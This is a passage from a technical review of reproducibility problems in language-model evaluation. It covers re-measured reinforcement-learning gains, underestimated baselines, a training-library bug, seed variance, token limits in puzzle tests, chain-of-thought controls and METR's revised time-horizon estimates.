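The evidence on evaluation software is weaker. One model scored 26.6% with both LightEval and Evalchemy, while s1.1-7B scored 22.2% with LightEval and 17.7% with Evalchemy. Each score is an average of only three runs. If s1.1-7B's runs varied as much here as in the main results, the gap between its two scores is about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

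### The re-measured scores

For the main comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran every model with LightEval on the same type of rented machine. They averaged ten runs on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 (a 40-question competition set), and three runs on larger tests such as MATH-500, which has 500 problems. The token limit was 32,768, or 4,096 for models based on Qwen2.5-Math. They used the best sampling settings found for each model, so the temperature was not held constant across models.

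| Model | Added training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B** | None | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS (three versions) | Reinforcement | 28.9–31.3 | 21.3–24.7 | 84.1–85.1 |
| II-Thought | Reinforcement | 32.0 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| STILL-3 | Reinforcement | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
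| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | None | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| LIMR | Reinforcement | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | Reinforcement | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | None | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| s1.1 | Supervised | 19.0 | 21.0 | 80.8 |
| OpenThinker | Supervised | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

The models in bold are the starting points for those below them. Open-RS was the clearest failure to reproduce. Its developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems. In the new measurements, the three versions gained 0.2 to 2.6 points on AIME 2024, −2.3 to 3.5 on AMC and −0.6 to 1.3 on OlympiadBench. The original evaluation had also used LightEval and averaged 32 runs, so too few runs can't explain the difference.

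Among the models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, Hochlehnert and colleagues found a robust improvement only in DeepScaleR. They describe the gains of FastCuRL and II-Thought as modest and attribute the smaller gains on AIME 2025 to overfitting. They found no significant improvement in STILL-3.

A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations puts the gains on AIME 2024 at 3.2 standard errors for DeepScaleR, 3.7 for FastCuRL and 2.6 for STILL-3. STILL-3's gain would therefore pass an ordinary significance test on these 30 questions, but not after Holm's correction for the nine models trained from the same starting point. FastCuRL's gain on AIME 2025 is 2.3 standard errors, which is some evidence that its improvement carried over. Hochlehnert and colleagues argue that the improvements fall within the range of the starting model's individual runs. This is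 a fair objection to a claim based on one run, but it is too strict for an average of ten and would rule out even DeepScaleR's gain.

Reinforcement learning helped more when the starting model had not already been trained on a stronger model's solutions. LIMR and Oat-Zero scored 12 to 15 points higher than Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. On AIME 2024 they scored 10.0 and 7.3 points higher, but on AIME 2025 the differences were only −0.9 and +0.1 points.

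Supervised fine-tuning gave larger gains than reinforcement learning, and they held on both years' problems. OpenThinker improved on its starting model by 18.2 points on AIME 2024 and 18.7 on AIME 2025. But the two methods weren't compared on equal terms, because OpenThinker and s1.1 learned from full solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, whereas reinforcement learning used only a check on the final answer.

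Hochlehnert and colleagues also conclude that Qwen's own instruction-tuned models generally beat the versions that other groups trained with reinforcement learning. Shao, Li and colleagues point out in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that Qwen's developers had already used reinforcement learning on the instruction-tuned models. The result is therefore not evidence that supervised training alone works better. Open Reasoner Zero, one of the other groups' models, did beat Qwen's instruction-tuned 7B model on five of the six benchmarks.

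### Under-measured starting models

Researchers can overstate a model's gain by underestimating its starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made this objection in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), an analysis of seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. They compared the starting scores in each paper with Qwen's official figures or with those from the Hochlehnert study, which had Prabhu as one of its two senior authors. Most of the papers had reported much lower starting scores, and in several cases the trained model scored below the official or Hochlehnert figure for the untrained one.

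*Spurious Rewards* was one of the seven. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Their starting score was 49.4%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model. Measured from 64.3%, the gains would be 6.5 and 14.2 points.

That subtraction mixes scores from two protocols. The prompt that raises the untrained model's score might also raise the trained model's score. Chandak and colleagues did not rerun the trained models, so their comparison casts doubt on the size of the gains but does not establish what the gains would be under a better protocol. They also acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because Qwen's official figures come from prompts with worked examples. They argue that training which improves reasoning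 should at least beat a change of prompt, which requires no training.

The full version of *Spurious Rewards*, from June 2025, has an appendix on prompts. It does not mention the critique, but it bears directly on the objection. Shao and colleagues tested the untrained model on MATH-500 with five prompts:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Replies in a readable format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
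| The words "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| From SimpleRL-Zoo, another training project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| From Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The prompt alone therefore explains most of the 15-point disagreement over the starting score. The prompt that produced the most readable replies did not give the highest accuracy, so readable formatting is not the whole reason. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post published with the paper, the Spurious Rewards team accepts that this sensitivity makes absolute scores less comparable across papers, but maintains that its results hold across prompts.

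Shao and colleagues also repeated the training under each prompt. Qwen's default, the "Math Problem:" prompt and the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt all led to similar final accuracy. If a better prompt raises the starting score but not the final one, the gain from training shrinks, as the critics suspected. Random rewards brought the model to 70.8%, only 2 points above what the placeholder text achieved without training, which is about the standard error of a single score on 500 questions. Rewarding correct answers brought it to 78.5%, nearly 10 points above the best prompt without any training.

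Random rewards can have an effect because GRPO limits how far each update may change the model, and this limit tends to reinforce whatever the model already does often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. These solutions were more accurate than the rest. After training with random rewards, the share was above 90%. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a toy problem with two equally good options, where GRPO drifted towards the option the model already chose more often and a simpler algorithm did not. Random rewards often did not help models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo. In an abstract revised in February 2026, Shao and colleagues state that large gains on Qwen models can occur without any real improvement in capability.

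*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), another of the seven papers, includes its own check on the starting model. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem raised its score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. In an appendix experiment, rewarding the model only for giving its final answer in a readable form, whether or not the answer was correct, raised the score to about 65%. Most of the gain could therefore come from better formatting, although rewarding correct answers to the same problem added about 7 points more.

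A second language model, judging the untrained model's replies without regard to format, marked 35.8% correct, almost the same as the original 36.0%, so the low starting score was not simply a marking error. Wang and colleagues suggest that repetition may have kept some replies from reaching an answer, since up to about 40% of replies ended in repeated text. They also put the training problem and a worked solution into the prompt, without any training. This raised the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after training on the problem.

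### Software bugs in the baseline

Researchers can also underestimate a baseline by training the comparison model badly. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) examined methods that mix supervised and reinforcement learning. Several papers had reported that these methods beat the standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

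Limozin and colleagues traced much of that advantage to a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. Training programs often split a batch of examples into smaller pieces and add up each piece's corrections before updating the model. In one memory-saving mode, DeepSpeed used only the corrections from the first piece. A smaller bug in another program weighted the pieces incorrectly. The mixed methods used software without DeepSpeed, so the main bug weakened only the supervised models they were compared with.

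Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.3% on six benchmarks with both bugs present and 54.0% with both fixed, close to the 53.8% from a separate training program. Each figure averages three complete training runs. In another paper, a low learning rate and other poor settings had weakened the baseline, and better settings reduced the paper's reported advantage from 7.6 points to 2.1.

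After the repairs, the standard sequence averaged 57.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2% for the best published mixed method. Limozin and colleagues reran two of the mixed methods, but only once each. One of them, LUFFY, averaged 46.3%, below its published 50.1%. On three tests of science and general knowledge, however, the best mixed method's published average was higher, at 62.5% against 59.9% for the standard sequence.

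These experiments also give better evidence that reinforcement learning can help a model that has already learned from a stronger one. The training raised the average score on the mathematics benchmarks from 52.2% to 57.0%, and the averages varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points between training runs. The gain was again much smaller on the newer competition problems, at 1.6 points on AIME 2025 compared with 6.8 on AIME 2024.

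### Variation between training runs

Repeating the evaluation of one trained model doesn't show how a second training run would have turned out. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeated training on the same data and settings, with only the random seed changed. The results varied by about twice the sampling error that papers usually report.

Reinforcement learning results can vary widely between seeds. In *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026), four runs of ordinary GRPO on an arithmetic puzzle differed only in their seed. Two ended at 7.7% accuracy and the others at 43 to 47%. No run scored close to the average of 26.4%, and a researcher with only one run could have concluded either that the method worked or that it failed.

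*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) reports two extra training runs that changed one conclusion and supported another. In the main run, a modified version of GRPO solved 8.6% of AIME problems per attempt, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary version. In the two extra runs, the modified version was 0.1 and 0.5 points worse. But when each model had 256 attempts at every problem, the modified version solved more problems in all three runs, by 2.3 to 4.4 points.

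Some recent papers routinely report several training runs. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared two training methods, using the same three seeds for both at each of two model sizes and averaging scores over 32 answers per problem. The new method led by 1.9 to 2.4 points in all six pairs of runs. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists the scores for individual seeds and provides a script for reproducing them. It also reports that its starting model scored below the developer's published figure, and notes that this discrepancy does not by itself prove an error in either evaluation.

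Papers still vary in whether they report multiple training runs. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) uses two seeds for most settings and one for its largest model, a limitation it acknowledges. In a neighbouring field, *SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers on reinforcement learning for cybersecurity. Thirty-eight did not discuss multiple training runs, and only 22 reported several runs and analysed the variation between them.

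More runs can also leave a ranking unresolved. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares variants of DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers instead of checking solutions as the model produces them. The variant with the largest gain on a set of school mathematics problems beat ordinary DPO by 4.1 points over five seeds. This gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, because its p-value of 0.013 was above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. For 12 of the 20 variants, all five seeds produced exactly the same final training loss (the error that training tries to reduce), so changing the seed did not guarantee an independent training run.

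## Token limits in puzzle tests and chain-of-thought studies

A low token limit can make a model seem to lack ability, and critics raised this objection to *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a widely discussed Apple study. The researchers gave puzzles of increasing size to reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

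Most of the argument concerned two of the four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The model had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the results for each puzzle size come from 25 samples per model.

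Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that some answers could not fit within the limit and that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. (Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.)

### Whether the Tower of Hanoi answers fit

The player must move the other *n* − 1 disks out of the way before moving the largest, then move them back on top of it. The shortest solution for *n* disks therefore takes twice as many moves as the one for *n* − 1 disks, plus one, for a total of 2^*n* − 1. With 15 disks, that is 32,767 moves. Lawsen first gave a figure of five tokens per move, which makes more than 160,000 tokens. After checking with a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, Lawsen corrected the figure to ten, which doubles the total.

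| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 5 a move | Tokens at 10 a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 1,275 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 5,115 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 20,475 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 40,955 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 163,835 | 327,670 |

At ten tokens a move, the list of moves for 12 disks is the longest that fits within 64,000 tokens, and it fits only if the model writes it once. In the prompt, Shojaee and colleagues also asked for the complete list whenever the model explored a solution in its reasoning, and two copies of the 12-disk list would take 81,900 tokens. Lawsen was therefore right about the largest towers, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those with more than 12 disks from their revised paper.

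But accuracy collapsed at around seven or eight disks. An eight-disk solution takes about 4% of the token limit, and the first wrong move typically came after 40 to 50 of the 255 moves. Lawsen first calculated that at most six or seven disks would fit, assuming that models wrote out the whole list of moves at every step of their reasoning, but readers pointed out that models don't do this. Lawsen now accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models choose to stop early. Some outputs do include remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here", but stopping early would explain only an incomplete list, not an illegal move near its start.

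Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution. The models did this in under 5,000 tokens with very high accuracy, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. Asking for a program changes the task as well as the length of the answer. A model can write the standard program, which is in many textbooks, and still make mistakes when it carries out the steps itself. Similarly, Shojaee and colleagues found that models given the algorithm in the prompt still failed at about the same puzzle size as without it.

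### Whether the River Crossing puzzles have solutions

The objection to River Crossing was stronger. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original test included such puzzles and scored every attempt at them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues now report only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They add that most of the models failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

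Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept the original prompts with minor changes, used only solvable puzzles and ran each ten times. Gemini reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle is long but easy, because two complete pairs can cross and one pair can then bring the boat back, so no actor is ever without their agent. Repeating this moves everyone across in 197 crossings. Four or five pairs with a boat for three were much harder, and Gemini did worst with five.

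The test therefore caused the failures on six or more pairs, but not those on three pairs. However, the failures on three pairs were specific to the models in the Apple study, since Gemini had little trouble with a puzzle of the same size.

### Later tests of the Tower of Hanoi

Gemini still failed at the Tower of Hanoi when the test was changed to avoid long answers. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked it for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, and it failed consistently with about eight or more disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks, often moving the same disks back and forth without breaking a rule.

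When a model is asked for only a few moves at a time, the length of each answer can't explain its failures, but it must still make 255 correct moves to solve the eight-disk puzzle. If it makes each move correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of solving a puzzle with *n* disks is *p* raised to the power 2^*n* − 1. A *p* of 99.33% gives a success rate of 81% with five disks, 18% with eight and 0.1% with ten. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles. A small, constant error rate can therefore cause a sudden collapse in the success rate, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

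*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. The researchers asked for only the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, and numbered the disks in random order so that models could not recite a memorised solution. As they asked for more moves, accuracy fell along the curve they expected from small random errors adding up. Some of the Apple results fit less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but got past move 100 with ten. Setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero also did not prevent the collapse, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because the most probable token can still be wrong.

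Newer models have the same kind of difficulty at larger sizes. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. They report that accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell rapidly, often by more than 50%, beyond a size that depended on the puzzle. They regard an abrupt fall as a sign of pattern matching and a gradual one as a sign of real reasoning. But under the formula above, which also appears in their paper, a constant error rate produces an abrupt fall too. They also define the collapse point as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, and any falling curve has such a point. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these results do not show at what size today's models fail.

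### Cutting outputs at a common limit

Evaluators can avoid some of these disputes by letting models write at length and applying the limit to the saved outputs. In November 2026, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues did this with six models in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026). Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to reason in writing before it answers. The study's main panel of 29 other models, all open-weight, had a limit of 3,072 tokens with chain of thought and 1,024 when the prompt asked for the answer alone. The six additional models, with up to 675 billion parameters, ran with higher limits, and the researchers cut their outputs to the panel's limits before scoring.

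Cutting a long output to a lower token limit is usually equivalent to running the model under that limit, because the model chooses each token based on the text before it. If the limit exists only in the software that stops the model, the first 3,072 tokens don't depend on whether that software is set to stop at 3,072 or 30,000. If outputs vary from run to run, both methods are equally likely to produce any given output.

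This no longer holds when the limit affects what the model writes. If the model is told in the prompt that it has only 3,072 tokens, it may skip steps to fit, and cutting a longer output to that length won't show what it would have written. Software can have a similar effect if it ends the reasoning early to leave room for an answer, or resends the question after an incomplete reply. An output that stopped at 3,072 tokens also doesn't show how the model would have continued under a higher limit.

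A shared limit also favours models that write less. Ariel and colleagues ran eight models with a built-in reasoning mode at a limit of 30,720 tokens. These models averaged 85.5% on MATH-500, the set of competition problems from the previous section. Cutting the same outputs at 3,072 tokens lowered the average to 51.7%, compared with 90.2% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Even the higher limit cut off 12.8% of the outputs. Among the models with few cut-off outputs, the built-in mode did better than prompting. A limit of 3,072 tokens is reasonable for testing which method works best at that length, but it understates what the built-in mode can do.

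### Direct answers that contain reasoning

The gain from chain of thought is a model's accuracy with it minus its accuracy when answering directly. Ariel and colleagues obtained the direct answer in two ways. For a requested answer, they told the model to give only the final answer. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and let the model add at most 16 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. Only four of the 20 published comparisons they examined restricted the direct answer in any way.

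Many models reasoned in writing even when the prompt told them not to. On MATH-500, 43% of requested answers were longer than 16 tokens, and a language model that read a sample of these found reasoning in about two-thirds. The long answers were correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% with chain of thought. The accuracy of requested answers therefore already includes part of the benefit of chain of thought.

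The effect was large for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model and the study's most accurate on mathematics. With built-in reasoning switched off, its MATH-500 score with chain of thought was 2.7 points higher than with requested answers and 16.0 points higher than with forced ones.

Changing the type of direct answer also changed which models appeared to benefit most. It reversed the order of 18% to 21% of all pairs of models on the three main benchmarks, whereas switching between two random prompt templates reversed only 4% to 8%. Some, but not all, of these reversals involved very similar models. On MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both measures changed order.

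Most of the difference between the two gains came from the long answers. If long requested answers were as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers, then

gain over requested answers = (1 − *w*) × gain over forced answers

where *w* is the share of requested answers that are long. For Qwen4-Max, *w* was 79%, so the formula predicts 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. Across the panel on MATH-500, this correction reduced the number of reversed pairs from 84 to 24. It did not help on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, because many of the answers there are long names and length is a poor sign of reasoning.

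The choice between forced and requested direct answers can also change broader conclusions. On MATH-500, stronger models gained much more from chain of thought than weaker ones when measured against forced answers, but hardly more against requested ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, showing models five example problems with only their final answers lowered the accuracy of requested answers by 5.7 points and raised that of forced answers by 2.9. After seeing the examples, the models almost stopped writing out their reasoning, and the share of long requested answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%.

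Forced answers are also an imperfect control, because beginning a model's reply can change more than the amount of reasoning. One Qwen model rarely wrote a long reply when asked for a short answer, yet its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.2% to 50.7% when the researchers began its answer. Someone who plans to ask a model for short answers should measure the gain from reasoning against the model's accuracy when asked that way.

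The token limit had little effect on the comparison among the six additional models. Across the three main benchmarks, 9 of 45 pairs changed order when the researchers cut the outputs at the panel's limits, and 8 did when they left the outputs whole. The scoring rule mattered more, since 17 pairs changed order under a rule that accepted only answers inside a marked box. A Qwen model with 125 billion parameters usually left out the box when asked for the answer alone. On GSM8K, those answers scored 11.4% under that rule and 40.2% under one that also accepted unboxed answers.

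### Reruns at temperature zero

Rounding can make outputs differ even at temperature zero, as Kaplan's test on two machines showed. With double-precision numbers, adding 10^16, −10^16 and 1 from left to right gives 1, but adding the last two first gives 0, because the computer rounds their sum back to −10^16. Outputs can also differ on a single machine, because a server usually processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. These differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and everything it generates afterward is then based on a different text.

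Batch-invariant software adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Ariel and colleagues used it for Llama-3.1-70B, and when they reran 50 requests, all 50 outputs matched token for token. The 125-billion-parameter Qwen model ran on default software. Of its 50 reruns, one matched exactly and 41 received the same grade, right or wrong, as the original output. The difference between the two checks can't be attributed to the software alone, because they used different models and the Qwen sample contained only long outputs that had reached the panel's limit, which had more opportunities to diverge. The 82% agreement in grades has a 95% interval of about 69% to 90%.

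Outside providers may not offer repeatable outputs. The company that hosted a DeepSeek model for the study returned different text even with a fixed random seed, although the final answers matched within all 35 pairs of chain-of-thought replies that the researchers compared. Changes in individual answers tend to cancel out in an average. When Ariel and colleagues reran five models at a temperature of 0.7, the average gains changed by less than a point.

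In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) made larger checks in a set of studies that began with a small Qwen model trained on data about ageing. All their main runs used batch-invariant software at temperature zero. In October 2026 they had to move to another graphics processor of the same type, so they reran 900 requests for each of three models. Every output was identical. A later check of 800 requests for each of two models gave the same result.

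Batch-invariant software did not make outputs match across types of processor. When Xu and Chen ran the ageing model on a second type, about 58% of its outputs changed. But its accuracy changed by at most one point in any setting, and all nine of the main conclusions they rechecked stayed the same. When an untuned version of the model answered MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, on two types of processor, its two answers were both right or both wrong for 92.2% of the questions. They were identical for only 79.7%, because the two wrong answers sometimes differed.

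### A gain that replicated for the wrong reason

Xu and Chen began their studies after an apparent improvement to the ageing model turned out to come from a token limit. An automated search for better prompts and settings had started from a setting that allowed only 64 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together. The search found a large gain, which replicated on new questions. But a corrected re-evaluation showed that the starting setting had produced no readable answers to any of 556 questions. Switching the reasoning off, which the search had never tried, worked about as well as the new settings and used less than half as many tokens.

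To distinguish completing more answers from answering more accurately, Xu and Chen split a gain into three parts: questions that only the new setting answered readably, questions that both settings did, and questions that only the old one did. They tested SmolLM3-3B, another small model, on GSM8K. The old setting allowed 512 tokens with reasoning, and the new one allowed 1,500 tokens without it. The three parts were +19.7, −3.6 and −5.3 points, for a total gain of 10.8 points. Reasoning was therefore more accurate on the questions that both settings answered, and switching it off helped only because more answers were complete. In the first two studies, unreadable answers under the old setting accounted for most of the gain in 7 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

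A worse fault in the original experiment was that the program that sent the questions had included each correct answer in the conversation, as though the model had already given it. Repeating the experiment with the same program could not reveal the fault. Xu and Chen found it by inspecting the inputs, checking the number of tokens in each prompt and comparing the results with trivial baselines.

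## METR's time horizons: replacing one set of measurements with another

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely followed chart of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. During 2026 it changed the chart's tasks, the software that runs them and the statistical fit, so the same model could have several published figures. METR published its data and ran some models under both the old and new setups, which lets others check where the differences came from.

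### The 50% time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success on two-hour tasks on average, but its chance can vary widely from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the chart, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

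To find the human times, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If a task has no reliable times, METR usually uses an expert's estimate. Each model attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

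METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which is equivalent to

odds of success = (*h*/*t*)^*β*

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds of success are 1 to 1. A model with an eight-hour horizon and a *β* of 1 has odds of 8 to 1 on a one-hour task, a success rate of 89%. With a *β* of 0.5, its success rate on the same task is 74%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds are 4 to 1. For this model, it is two hours when *β* is 1 and half an hour when *β* is 0.5.

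The fitted curve has two parameters, so it cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. METR (2026) explains in a note on the method's limitations that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on tasks it rarely solves, because the curve becomes shallower.

Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and METR gives each task in a large family less weight. To calculate confidence intervals, it repeatedly resamples families, tasks and attempts from its data and refits the curve each time. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date and calculates the doubling time from the slope. Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

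### From version 1.0 to version 1.1

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced the original measurements. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, changed the definition or human time of 53 and kept 102 unchanged, which took the total from 170 to 228. Most of the changed or removed tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or an easy way to pass without doing the intended work.

The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for the strongest models. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks, compared with six of the original 14, and estimated the times for the rest.

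METR also moved from Vivaria, software it had developed itself, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some models had been so far behind the best when they came out that they were unlikely to affect the trend. METR gives old and new horizons for seven models, in minutes:

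| Model | Change | Version 1.0 (95% interval) | Version 1.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | −35% | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 (1106) | −57% | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7% | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | +29% | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | +18% | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | +55% | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
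| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11% | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Most of the new estimates lie within the old intervals, though the one for GPT-4 (1106) is just below its interval. The estimates fell for the two oldest models and rose for all the newer ones, which makes progress look faster.

### Separating the tasks from the software

To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks and three of those five on the new tasks, using both programs each time. The horizons are again in minutes.

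| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

For o3, switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered the time horizon by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. Switching to the new tasks raised it by 23% under Vivaria and by 53% under Inspect. How much of the overall rise from 94 to 119 minutes we attribute to tasks and how much to software therefore depends on which we change first. The software change accounts for a fall of 16 minutes if we make it first and a rise of 3 minutes if we make it second.

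Chance may explain part of this, because all four of o3's figures have wide intervals. On the old tasks, the interval is 49 to 171 minutes under Vivaria and 39 to 150 under Inspect. However, those intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and both programs ran the same tasks, so a paired comparison is the better test.

METR ran a paired t-test for each of the five models on the old tasks, comparing its success rate on each task under the two programs. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. Five independent tests at the 5% level would produce two or more false positives only about 2% of the time, so the software probably affected the results for at least one of these models. METR suggests that Vivaria's scaffold, including its prompts, helped them perform slightly better.

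METR also compared the two programs task by task, across the models. Vivaria gave the higher score on 51 tasks and Inspect on 31, but the difference was significant for only three tasks, about as many as chance would produce. METR attributes the imbalance mainly to GPT-4o and o3, and found no systematic pattern in the tasks with the largest differences.

METR concludes that the software explains a relatively small share of the changes in its estimates. Results from the three models that ran on the new tasks under both programs support this, but none was near the frontier by January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by 34% when the software changed, although its average success rate did not differ significantly. Relatively few of the old tasks were long enough to challenge such a model, so a handful of results could change its horizon substantially.

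METR could not complete the change for every model. It measured GPT-4-32k (0314) and o1-preview on the new tasks while those models were still available, but only under Vivaria. Version 1.1 therefore still contains two results from the old software.

### The stitched trend

Since METR did not rerun any model from before 2023, version 1.1 has no long-term trend of its own. METR made one by combining the new estimates with the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time of this stitched trend was 196.5 days, almost the same as the original 195.8. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell much more:

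| Models in the trend | Version 1.0 (95% interval) | Version 1.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days (stitched) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 131 days is 21% shorter than one of 165 days and gives 26% more doublings per year, 2.8 instead of 2.2. METR describes this as progress being 20% faster, which is close to the drop in doubling time but understates the rise in the rate. Horizons would grow about 4.6-fold in a year at the old rate and about 6.9-fold at the new one.

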